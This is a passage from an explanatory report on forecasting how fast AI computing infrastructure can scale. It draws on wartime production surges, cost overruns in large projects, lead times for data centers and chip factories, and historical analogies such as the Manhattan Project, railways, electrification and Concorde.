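| 0.07 | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| 0.11 | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| 0.37 | 22% | 28% | Too recent to measure |

All three technologies grew at a slower percentage rate once they were larger. If carbon capture started at 0.37 billion tonnes in 2030 and grew as fast as nuclear power did at the matching stage, it would reach 4.3 billion tonnes in 2040. At nuclear power's earlier rate of 35% a year, it would reach 7.4 billion. For later decades, Kazlou and colleagues compared the largest amount added in one year, as a share of the whole market, instead of percentage growth.

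*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) describes the general method, which it calls a feasibility space. The researcher defines the expansion in question, collects past cases, and measures their speed, adjusting for size. The researcher then plots the cases on a chart against a characteristic that affects speed, such as the size of the country's power system, and checks whether the planned expansion falls in a zone with many precedents, few, or none. Finally, the researcher adds the inside view by considering what is special about the new case.

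The main difficulty is choosing the cases, because stricter criteria make them more relevant but leave fewer of them. One study that Jewell and Cherp describe looked at how quickly countries stopped using fossil fuels for electricity. It excluded small countries and declines caused by war or economic collapse, because they were too unlike a planned transition. By that standard, the wartime cases would not belong in a forecast of peacetime production.

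### How well the precedents fit AI

Fast growth from a small base is weak evidence of how fast a large industry can grow. Humanoid robot production has been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to 16 million in 2030, even without a demand shock. Denain and Rivière do not trust the trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

Comparing a new industry with a large existing one can instead overstate how much the new one could produce. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the roughly 90 million cars that companies make each year, at about 1,500 kg each. If car factories switched to 80 kg robots and managed half their present output by weight, they could make about 840 million a year. The calculation ignores specialized parts such as reducers, whose present supply would limit production to less than a thousandth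 of that number. Switching products can also lower productivity. US manufacturing productivity fell sharply in 1942, when factories began to make goods they had little experience with.

Wartime governments also had powers that AI companies lack. They could order car factories to make tanks, and they could cut civilian demand. In 1942 the US government's Rubber Survey Committee recommended nationwide gasoline rationing and a 35-mph speed limit, largely to save tires. An AI company can outbid other buyers of memory chips, but it cannot ration their purchases. Governments also accepted the loss when demand for weapons collapsed at the end of the war. TSMC would bear the loss itself if demand for its chips collapsed, so it expands more cautiously. Artillery shells are a closer match in this respect, since Western governments mostly placed orders with existing manufacturers. Shell production grew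 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than US tank production.

Some people expect profit to drive production as effectively as government orders. In the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one writer argues that early profit margins of 90–99% would create huge incentives, but concedes that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

A more serious problem is that lists of past surges leave out failed attempts. All six of Denain and Rivière's cases are surges that happened, and crash programs such as the Manhattan Project are famous because they worked. Odenweller and colleagues also took their growth rates from successful technologies. Carbon capture is an example of an attempted surge that fell short. If companies had carried out all the plans from its first boom, capacity would now be about 0.27 billion tonnes a year instead of 0.04 billion. A forecaster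 who thinks a third of attempted surges fail should put about a third of the probability near the 3.2 million humanoids a year that the old trend would produce.

Demand for AI could also exceed demand for anything in these lists. Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to replace much of human labor would be worth far more than tanks or shells. Spending on computing is already growing at wartime rates. Anthropic's grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of this money adds no output, however, because it only raises prices or takes chips from other buyers.

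Parts of the AI supply chain have already grown at rates comparable to the wartime surges. TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging grew about 2.2-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, not much slower than wartime output of US fighter planes. But ASML plans to increase its output of EUV machines only about 1.3-fold a year through 2028. Much of the difference comes from lead times. Workers in West Virginia built a rubber plant in nine months, but on the timetable given by TSMC's chief executive, a chip fab begun at the end of 2027 would reach full output between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. Past surges are therefore better evidence about how much packaging the industry could add by 2030 than about how many advanced processor dies it could make.

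## Delays, cost overruns and cancellations in large projects

Forecasts based on wartime surges leave out most of the attempts that failed. Records of ordinary large projects are a less favorable sample, and forecasters can use them to correct developers' plans for data centers, power plants and chip factories.

### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, helped turn the outside view into a planning method called reference class forecasting. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes a version with three steps:

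1. Choose a set of past projects similar to the new one.
2. Find out how far their final costs exceeded the estimates, and arrange the results as a distribution.
3. Raise the new estimate until the risk of exceeding it is one the funder will accept, then adjust again if the project looks riskier or safer than the others.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an example for British railways. Half of the past projects exceeded their estimates by more than 40%, and a tenth by more than 68%. For a line that planners expect to cost £4 billion, a funder should therefore add £1.6 billion to the budget if they accept a 50% risk of overrun, or £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk.

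The method also widens the range of likely costs to match the spread of past results, as *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), it helps most with projects that an organization has never attempted. Planners tend to resist it for those projects because they think theirs is unique. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) argues that this belief leads to poor results.

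British government guidance requires planners to add such uplifts. Some evidence suggests that this works. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that overruns in the UK fell after the government adopted the method.

### Overruns by type of project

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. It measures each overrun from the final decision to invest and adjusts for inflation. The table shows ten of the types.

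| | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil thermal power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

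The averages make a typical project look worse than it was. Only about half of the 11,011 projects cost more than their estimates, and a minority with very large overruns pulled the averages up. This is clearest in IT, where *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024) reports that projects more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 447%. Those projects made up 18% of IT projects and would alone add about 80 percentage points to the IT average. Since that average is 73%, the other IT projects must have finished slightly under budget on average.

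Flyvbjerg and his coauthors think the safest projects do well because they repeat a standard unit, such as a solar panel. They put solar, wind, transmission and pipelines in one group and the other 19 types in another, then fitted a Pareto distribution to the overruns in each:

share of projects costing more than x times the estimate ∝ x^(−α)

For the standardized group α was 2.63, so doubling x cuts the share of projects above it to about a sixth. Doubling x only halves the share for the other group, where α was 0.97. A Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has an infinite average, so in practice the average of past cases in that second group would be a poor guide to the next one.

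This test is weaker than it looks. No accepted measure of modularity exists, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the 23 project types by overrun and classified the top four as modular, which made a difference in overruns between the groups almost certain. IT also makes up more than half of the bespoke group, and in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2026) it is the only type with an α of 1 or less. The claim that bespoke projects in general have unlimited risk may therefore mostly reflect IT.

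### A data center with its own power plant

None of the 23 types is a data center, so a forecaster has to combine the most similar ones. Planners of fusion power plants, which nobody has built yet, similarly use a mixture of nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for a data center, and $2 billion on a gas power plant beside it. The closest types in the table are buildings and fossil thermal power. If the company adds 50% to both estimates, its budget becomes:

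$10 billion × 1.5 + $2 billion × 1.5 = $18 billion

Judging by past projects, this leaves a 28% chance that the data center exceeds its share of the budget and a 15% chance that the power plant does. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one goes over is:

1 − 0.72 × 0.85 ≈ 39%

If the company also buys $35 billion of chips at a fixed price, the extra $6 billion raises the total project cost by only 13%. Delay could cost more. If the chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one wastes about $7 billion, unless the company can install them elsewhere.

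The last step is to ask how this project differs from past ones. Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power lowest for solar* reports that a 2025 study of energy projects found particularly large overruns for projects above 1,561 megawatts. A very large gas plant may therefore need a bigger uplift. A data center made of identical halls may need a smaller uplift than a typical building, because workers can apply what they learn on the first hall to the rest.

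The choice of class matters more than these adjustments. If the company powered the site with solar panels, the average overrun on that part would fall from 18% to 1%. The table covers only cost, and a project that goes 50% over budget does not necessarily take 50% longer.

### Bias, strategy or selection

Researchers disagree about why overruns are so common. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, blame human behavior. They argue that some planners are honestly too optimistic, while others understate costs to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg had reasoned earlier that if the mistakes were innocent, about as many estimates would be too high as too low.

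Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that projects can consistently run over budget even when cost estimates are honest and unbiased on average. Suppose ten possible data centers would each cost $10 billion. Engineers estimate $8 billion for five and $12 billion for the other five, so their errors cancel out. If the company builds the five with the lower estimates, each goes 25% over budget.

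To see how large this selection effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 transport projects that Sweden had considered and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors to create unbiased estimates, then selected the 100 projects that appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the typical error was 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated. When it was 50%, they cost about 30% more. Tougher competition made the overruns larger. Studies of real projects have found average overruns of 0% to 50%, so selection could account for much of the problem. This doesn't rule out deception, for which Eliasson and Fosgerau think there is also good evidence.

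The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. In Eliasson's later study of Swedish projects, costs rose an average of 28% between early and late planning, but only 7% after the final decision to build. He blames the government's reluctance to reconsider a project once it is in the national plan. Flyvbjerg measures from the formal decision to build, but he and his coauthors concede that the real decision often comes earlier, when the estimate is lower.

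A forecaster can use the average overrun without knowing its cause, as long as companies choose and estimate new projects as they did the old ones. The cause matters more when comparing proposals. If projects overrun because companies pick those with the lowest estimates, the cheapest or fastest of many data center plans deserves the most suspicion, even if its planners are honest. An estimate shown to investors deserves a larger correction than an internal one if developers deliberately understate costs and schedules to win support.

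### Pioneer plants

Overruns are also larger when part of a project is new. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential data on 44 plants from 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study commissioned by the US Department of Energy. Most of the plants were the first of their kind.

Three factors explained most of the variation in how far costs exceeded estimates: how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how thoroughly planners had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes mattered less than people in the industry believed. More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after startup. The best predictors of poor performance were new technology and the handling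 of solids, which can clog and wear out equipment.

Untried steps do so much damage partly because the worst step limits the whole plant (the minimum rule). If each new step independently has an 80% chance of working as designed in its first year, a plant with three new steps has only a 51% chance of meeting its goal. New steps also make costs harder to estimate, because engineers have no bills from earlier plants to work from.

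The study is useful for forecasting because planners could have identified these risk factors before spending much money. But its sample is only 44 plants, all more than 40 years old. The study is better evidence about which projects will have problems than about how much they will overrun.

By this standard, a data center with ordinary gas turbines is a fairly safe project, while one that relies on a new type of reactor is a pioneer plant. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry conference in October 2026 listed immature technology among the obstacles to US data centers, along with power, construction speed and funding.

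Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, is a more recent example of a process with many untried steps. David Humbird's *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021) concluded that cultured meat would probably remain too expensive to be an everyday food. He argued that slow cell growth, waste products and damage from stirring would limit the size of the tanks and the density of the cells. He also expected producers to need sterile plants and highly purified nutrients, both expensive.

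The Dutch consultancy CE Delft published a much more favorable study the same year. Its low price for the meat depends on producers achieving both denser cultures and much cheaper growth factors (the proteins that make cells multiply), and on investors accepting a slower return. Humbird's analysis stays closer to what existing equipment can do, and the RAND results suggest that it is the better guide to the first large plants. CE Delft's study is more useful as a list of what would have to change.

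### From announcement to completion

Flyvbjerg's cost figures cover only finished projects, because nobody knows what an abandoned project would have cost. To forecast capacity, one also needs to know what share of announced capacity companies actually build.

That share varies widely. When the Swedish government revises its transport plan every four years, it usually drops only a few projects and often none. But Kazlou and colleagues found that 88% of planned carbon capture capacity was never built. Developers withdraw most of their requests to connect new power plants to the US grid, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* reports. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Odenweller and Ueckerdt found that companies finished very little of the hydrogen capacity due in 2023 on time.

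Much of the difference comes from how firm the plans were. Swedish projects enter the plan with government backing, whereas a company can announce a hydrogen plant before it has money or customers. A developer can also request grid connections for several sites and build on only one. The rates also don't all measure the same thing. A hydrogen plant that opens a year late counts as a failure in a study of punctuality, but it still adds to capacity.

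Announced data centers should therefore not all get the same completion rate. Suppose companies are building 10 GW and have announced another 40 GW. If they finish 90% of the first group and 25% of the second, they will add 19 GW:

10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.25 = 19 GW

Applying the failure rate for carbon capture to all 50 GW would leave only 6 GW, less than the companies are already building. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is worth checking whether a developer has a site, a power supply, funding and chips on order.

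### Why larger clusters may take longer

Project schedules might get longer, even if every project finishes on time. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that this will slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much the resulting AI earns, and decide whether to continue. The larger each expansion is, the longer they have to wait for that information.

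| Company's investment in computing | What it has to wait for | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

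Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years, or about one year per tenfold increase. Epoch AI uses one year as its best guess, though elsewhere in the same article it implies eight months and says four months is plausible.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The estimated delay is about five years because Epoch AI lets delays accumulate, so it depends on how often investors stop to wait as well as on how long each wait lasts. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would give a delay of less than two years, since growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

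The slowdown would affect a company's total computing power before it affected the largest training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing the computing power used in the largest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their chips to them.

More than half of the added lead time in the table comes from the last step, building a new chip factory. That step may matter less than it appears, because TSMC builds factories for many customers and starts before it has all their orders. So an AI company that needs more chips in 2029 may not have to wait for a factory to be built from scratch.

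Developers can also build faster than the table assumes. xAI finished its Colossus data center, which has over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although one to two years is more usual. Large sites can open one building at a time, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. But Meta's Hyperion site, planned to exceed 1.5 GW, was expected to take four to five years.

The strongest evidence against the argument would be companies committing to the next expansion before they see the results of the last. This is already happening to some extent. ASML's customers, for example, have made down payments on future machines. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Epoch used in 2025. Some of that increase reflects higher prices, and much of the capacity now opening was ordered before the longest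 lead times applied. The argument would be hard to defend if computing power were still growing that fast in 2028 or 2029, or if gigawatt sites routinely opened as quickly as sites a tenth their size.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long slower growth in computing power would delay new AI abilities. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

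In their model, the time horizon depends on how much computing goes into training and how efficiently algorithms use it. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Slower growth in computing therefore holds back progress in both ways, and the model reduces to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

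If the logarithmic growth rate of computing fell to half its past value, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect training compute. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, as their forecasting model predicts, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. If returns are diminishing, a slowdown would cause longer delays. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, AI reaches week-long tasks seven years later than the past trend implies, instead of two.

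The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend suggests. Completing them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

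This forecast doesn't use Epoch AI's lead times, so it is not independent evidence that a slowdown will happen. It also assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI systems doing research could make a much larger difference if they found better algorithms without many more experiments, but the model excludes this possibility. Nobody can test the forecast directly yet because the projected slowdown starts around 2028. The forecast would be wrong if growth in computing slowed but the time horizon kept doubling every seven months for several years.

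## How skeptics and optimists argue from history

Flyvbjerg and his coauthors could compare thousands of projects, but few technologies have transformed whole economies, so people who argue about the future of AI often rely on one or two famous cases. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says he too is looking for historical guides, though he finds this somewhat odd because a transformative technology is by definition new.

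Single historical cases can help with questions that supply-chain calculations leave out, such as whether investors will keep funding the scale-up. But they are easy to misuse, because one can find a precedent for almost any prediction about AI.

### The parts of an analogy

Suppose the owner of a busy café plans to open a second one across town and expects it to do just as well. Her argument has four parts:

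- **Past case:** the first café.
- **Shared features:** the same menu and prices, and a large office building next door.
- **Mechanism:** office workers buy coffee on their way in, which is why those features led to success.
- **Differences that could break the link:** people in the new building might work from home three days a week.

A critic of a historical analogy has to show that a difference between the two cases affects the mechanism the analogy relies on. A new café's blue walls, for example, are no objection to comparing it with other cafés, because wall color has nothing to do with why people buy coffee. Likewise, it isn't enough to point out that AI chips are not railways.

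### The Manhattan Project

In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb in practice. A bomb could use uranium-235, but this makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate it from the rest. Bohr said that producing enough would mean turning the whole country into a factory. According to the physicist Edward Teller, Bohr visited the American project during the war and told him that the Americans had done so.

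The US Army built three kinds of uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, including one in a building half a mile long. It also built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, which works in a bomb too. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. It tested its first bomb that July, about three years after the Army took charge.

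Bohr was right that the job needed industry on an enormous scale, but the $2 billion it cost was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Optimists can therefore cite his remark as a warning against mistaking a huge cost for a physical limit. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

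The project also shows how a determined government can get around a bottleneck. Copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver to use instead.

Skeptics can reply that the mechanism does not apply to AI. The government wanted a few bombs at almost any price and did not have to sell them, whereas AI companies need paying customers. No treasury holds mirrors that ASML could use in place of those from Zeiss. The physics was also well ahead of the engineering, since physicists could calculate from measured atomic masses how much energy fission would release. That makes the project a better precedent for building more chip factories, which TSMC already knows how to do, than for inventing AGI.

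Even a close match would be weak evidence about the odds of success. Suppose a forecaster initially considers every success rate for crash programs, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. If she picks one program at random and finds that it succeeded, her average estimate of the success rate should rise from 50% to 67%. If she instead picks a program because it is a famous success, her estimate should hardly move, since she could have found a famous success even if most crash programs fail.

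Some less famous programs failed. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to develop a nuclear-powered bomber and canceled the program in 1961, before any plane had flown on nuclear power. To estimate a probability, a forecaster would have to collect many programs, including obscure ones.

### Railways and fiber-optic cable

British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, and spending on railway construction peaked at about 7% of national income. Share prices then fell by more than half, and companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had approved.

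American telecom companies similarly overbuilt in the late 1990s, laying huge amounts of fiber-optic cable. Many people justified the spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest networks, spread this figure, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman compared the claim with the available data on traffic. They found that traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had otherwise roughly doubled each year. The two rates give very different results after three years:

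doubling every 100 days: 2^(1,095 ÷ 100) ≈ 2,000 times as much traffic

doubling every year: 2³ = 8 times as much

A company that believed the claim would have planned for about 250 times the actual traffic. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light through a single fiber, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Most of the new fiber lay unused for years, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

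Skeptics use the railway and fiber-optic booms to argue that a technology can be real and growing quickly while its investors still lose their money. Optimists point out that the tracks and cables stayed in use, and that cheap fiber later helped companies such as YouTube and Netflix. This reply is weaker for AI because chips may be useful for only about five years, so they could be nearly obsolete by the time demand recovered from a crash. The power plants, buildings and chip factories would last much longer.

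The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a skeptical essay from 2023, draws a different lesson from railways. It cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who concluded that railways added little to American growth because they were only somewhat better than canals and roads. By this reasoning, the value of AI depends on how much better or cheaper it is than the next best way to do the work. That comparison is useful, but Fogel's findings on 19th-century freight don't help to make it for AI.

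For bottleneck forecasts, the railway and fiber booms are mainly evidence about funding. They show that investors sometimes pay for more capacity than customers want, then stop suddenly. Funds are therefore less likely to run short while a boom lasts, but this pattern is a reason to doubt any 2030 forecast that assumes spending will grow smoothly until then.

### Factory electrification

London and New York had power stations by 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

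In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network's account of David's work. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. This brought almost no measurable gain, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, they could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

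Steam had followed a similar course. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam did little for British productivity before 1830. The industries that used it were still a small part of the economy, and workers had to move into factories before it could have its full effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, use electrification to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, though they do not expect it to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that companies must turn models into useful products, people must learn to use those products, and organizations and laws must then change. Better models do little to speed up that last step. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernize it are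 obvious.

Optimists can use the same history. Devine (1983) described the change from steam to electric drive as perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use. By his figures, steam supplied about 80% of factory power around 1900, and electric motors supplied about 78% by 1929. The transition took 45 years from the first use of a motor in a factory, but only about 30 from when motors had a 5% share. Anyone comparing it with AI therefore has to decide which point in the transition corresponds to the present.

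David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, pointed to the rapid productivity growth of the 1920s as a reason to expect a similar surge from computers. American productivity did grow faster from about 1995 to the mid-2000s, but this supports the analogy only modestly because the surge had already begun when they wrote. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* extends David's argument to AI and adds that a new technology can appear to reduce productivity at first.

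Electrification is also only one of several possible precedents. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it led to many further inventions, and the microscope's did because it made research more productive. AI could resemble all three, so calling it "the new electricity" leaves open how much it will matter.

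The most important difference between AI and earlier machines may be that AI can do mental work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people could still contribute brain power. Factory owners had to wait for engineers to work out better layouts. AI might shorten that kind of delay by helping companies redesign their own work. It would help less with other delays, because owners also kept old factories that still worked, and new laws take time to pass.

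An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide suggests that some delays are shorter than the analogy implies. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. This product change meant that people didn't have to change their habits, but reorganizing a hospital would be harder.

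The supply of computing could still grow quickly even if adoption is slow. US electricity generation grew roughly ninefold between 1902 and 1920, before most of the productivity gains from electrification arrived. Slow adoption would limit AI's expansion indirectly, by keeping revenue too low to pay for more chips. Power companies could wait for customers because their equipment lasted for decades, but owners of AI chips have only a few years to earn back the cost.

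### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s, American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s until 2003, but Britain and France built only 20, and airlines flew 14 of those. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year, and the US Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971.

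Concorde worked, but few people would pay enough to cover its running costs. If a supersonic ticket costs $4,000 more than an ordinary one and saves four hours, it makes sense only for passengers who value their time at more than $1,000 an hour. Airlines could also buy the Boeing 747, which carried several times as many people and used much less fuel per passenger. With so few Concordes on order, the manufacturers had little chance to cut costs through experience.

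To a skeptic, this shows that engineers can solve every technical problem and still have a product that won't sell in quantity. Optimists tend to blame regulation. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The Gradient also cites the ban, but as a sign that governments can hold back AI as well. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because airlines bought few Concordes even for flights over the ocean. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so its effect on airlines may become clearer.

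Concorde is a poor precedent for AI as a whole. Air travel grew several times over while Concorde was in service, because airlines found a cheaper way to carry more people. Concorde is more like one particular way around a bottleneck, such as orbital data centers. These could also work but cost more than data centers on the ground, while computing on the ground kept growing.

### Reference class tennis

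Each of these cases can lead to a different forecast for AI. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side responds with a class of past cases that supports its own view. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson and a forum user called taw, who had both appealed to the outside view but disagreed completely about AI. The table shows their reference classes, the one Yudkowsky said he would choose if forced to pick one, and one from The Gradient.

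| | Reference class | What happened before | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs that a new world is coming | None came true | No transformation |
| The Gradient | Major inventions since the steam engine | Long-run growth per person in the leading economy never exceeded 3% a year | Probably no more than 3% |
| Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Growth became far faster each time | An economy that doubles every week or two |
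| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | The old patterns no longer applied | Changes far larger than past trends suggest |

Hanson's reference class has the most detailed data. According to Yudkowsky's account, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth in each stage was therefore about 60 to 270 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to 3 to 14 weeks, somewhat longer than Hanson's estimate. But three jumps are a very small sample, and the series switches from brain size to population to economic output.

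The problem is just as serious for narrower questions, as Odenweller and colleagues' two very different estimates for Europe's hydrogen target showed.

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for tasks such as homework, because a student's next essay is as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. He argues that self-improving AI differs from the invention of farming far more than one essay differs from another. He would rather reason about causes and accept that his predictions will be vague.

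He had made a similar argument in an email discussion five years earlier, claiming that no past cases were close enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that comparisons don't need such close matches. He suggested looking at earlier occasions when someone had predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. This is a clever answer because claims of uniqueness have a track record, but using it would require counting how often such claims were right, and the count would depend on what qualifies as unique.

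In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He proposed comparing how well different concepts, such as "intelligence" or "growth mode", had worked in earlier forecasts. That would be more productive than each side citing its own reference class, though few people have kept records of how well such forecasts did.

### Whether to drop the term "outside view"

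Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later coauthored the AI 2027 scenario, once encouraged people to use the outside view much more. In 2019 he reviewed the results of a large forecasting tournament in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he recommended that people stop using the term.

He had noticed that people now used "outside view" to mean many different things. Some meant reference class forecasting, the original meaning. Others meant extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of "outside views" and his list of "inside views". He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

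Kokotajlo thinks all these methods are sometimes useful, but he objects when people cite research that supports reference classes in particular as if it supported the others too. Someone who says "the outside view is that AI progress will slow" may be relying on a dataset or only on a feeling that fast progress would be strange. If the speaker had to say "reference class" or "analogy" instead, a listener would know what to ask next.

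The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that the methods do have something in common, since most of them rely on statistical patterns and don't require a causal model of the event. He had rarely found the term confusing in conversation, and he thought most intellectuals pay too little attention to this kind of evidence.

Garfinkel also used forecasting tournaments to answer the complaint about reference class tennis. Tournament forecasters who use reference classes do well, even though they can choose among many classes when predicting a coup or an election and have no clear rule for picking one. He called this only slight evidence that reference classes work for other subjects, where the choice might be much harder.

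That caution matters for AI. Tournament questions usually resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn which comparisons work. Forecasters also have many past elections and coups to compare, but nobody has yet seen a 40-fold expansion of AI computing. Garfinkel's argument therefore supports a forecast of next year's chip shipments more than one of the economy after AGI.

Garfinkel also gave an example of an outside view that doesn't rely on a list of similar technologies. Some people had argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI might arrive once computers matched the human brain. He pointed out that earlier writers had already announced insect-level AI, and that one of them dated it to the 1970s. That history is a good reason to distrust the argument, whether or not one calls this reasoning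 an outside view.

Kokotajlo is right that people should name their method, but they can do so without giving up the term "outside view." One reviewer of his post suggested asking anyone who uses the term to be more specific. Here, that means asking which past cases the forecaster counted.

### Rival views of technological history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and philosophy, not about the technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and say that three questions separate them:

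- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
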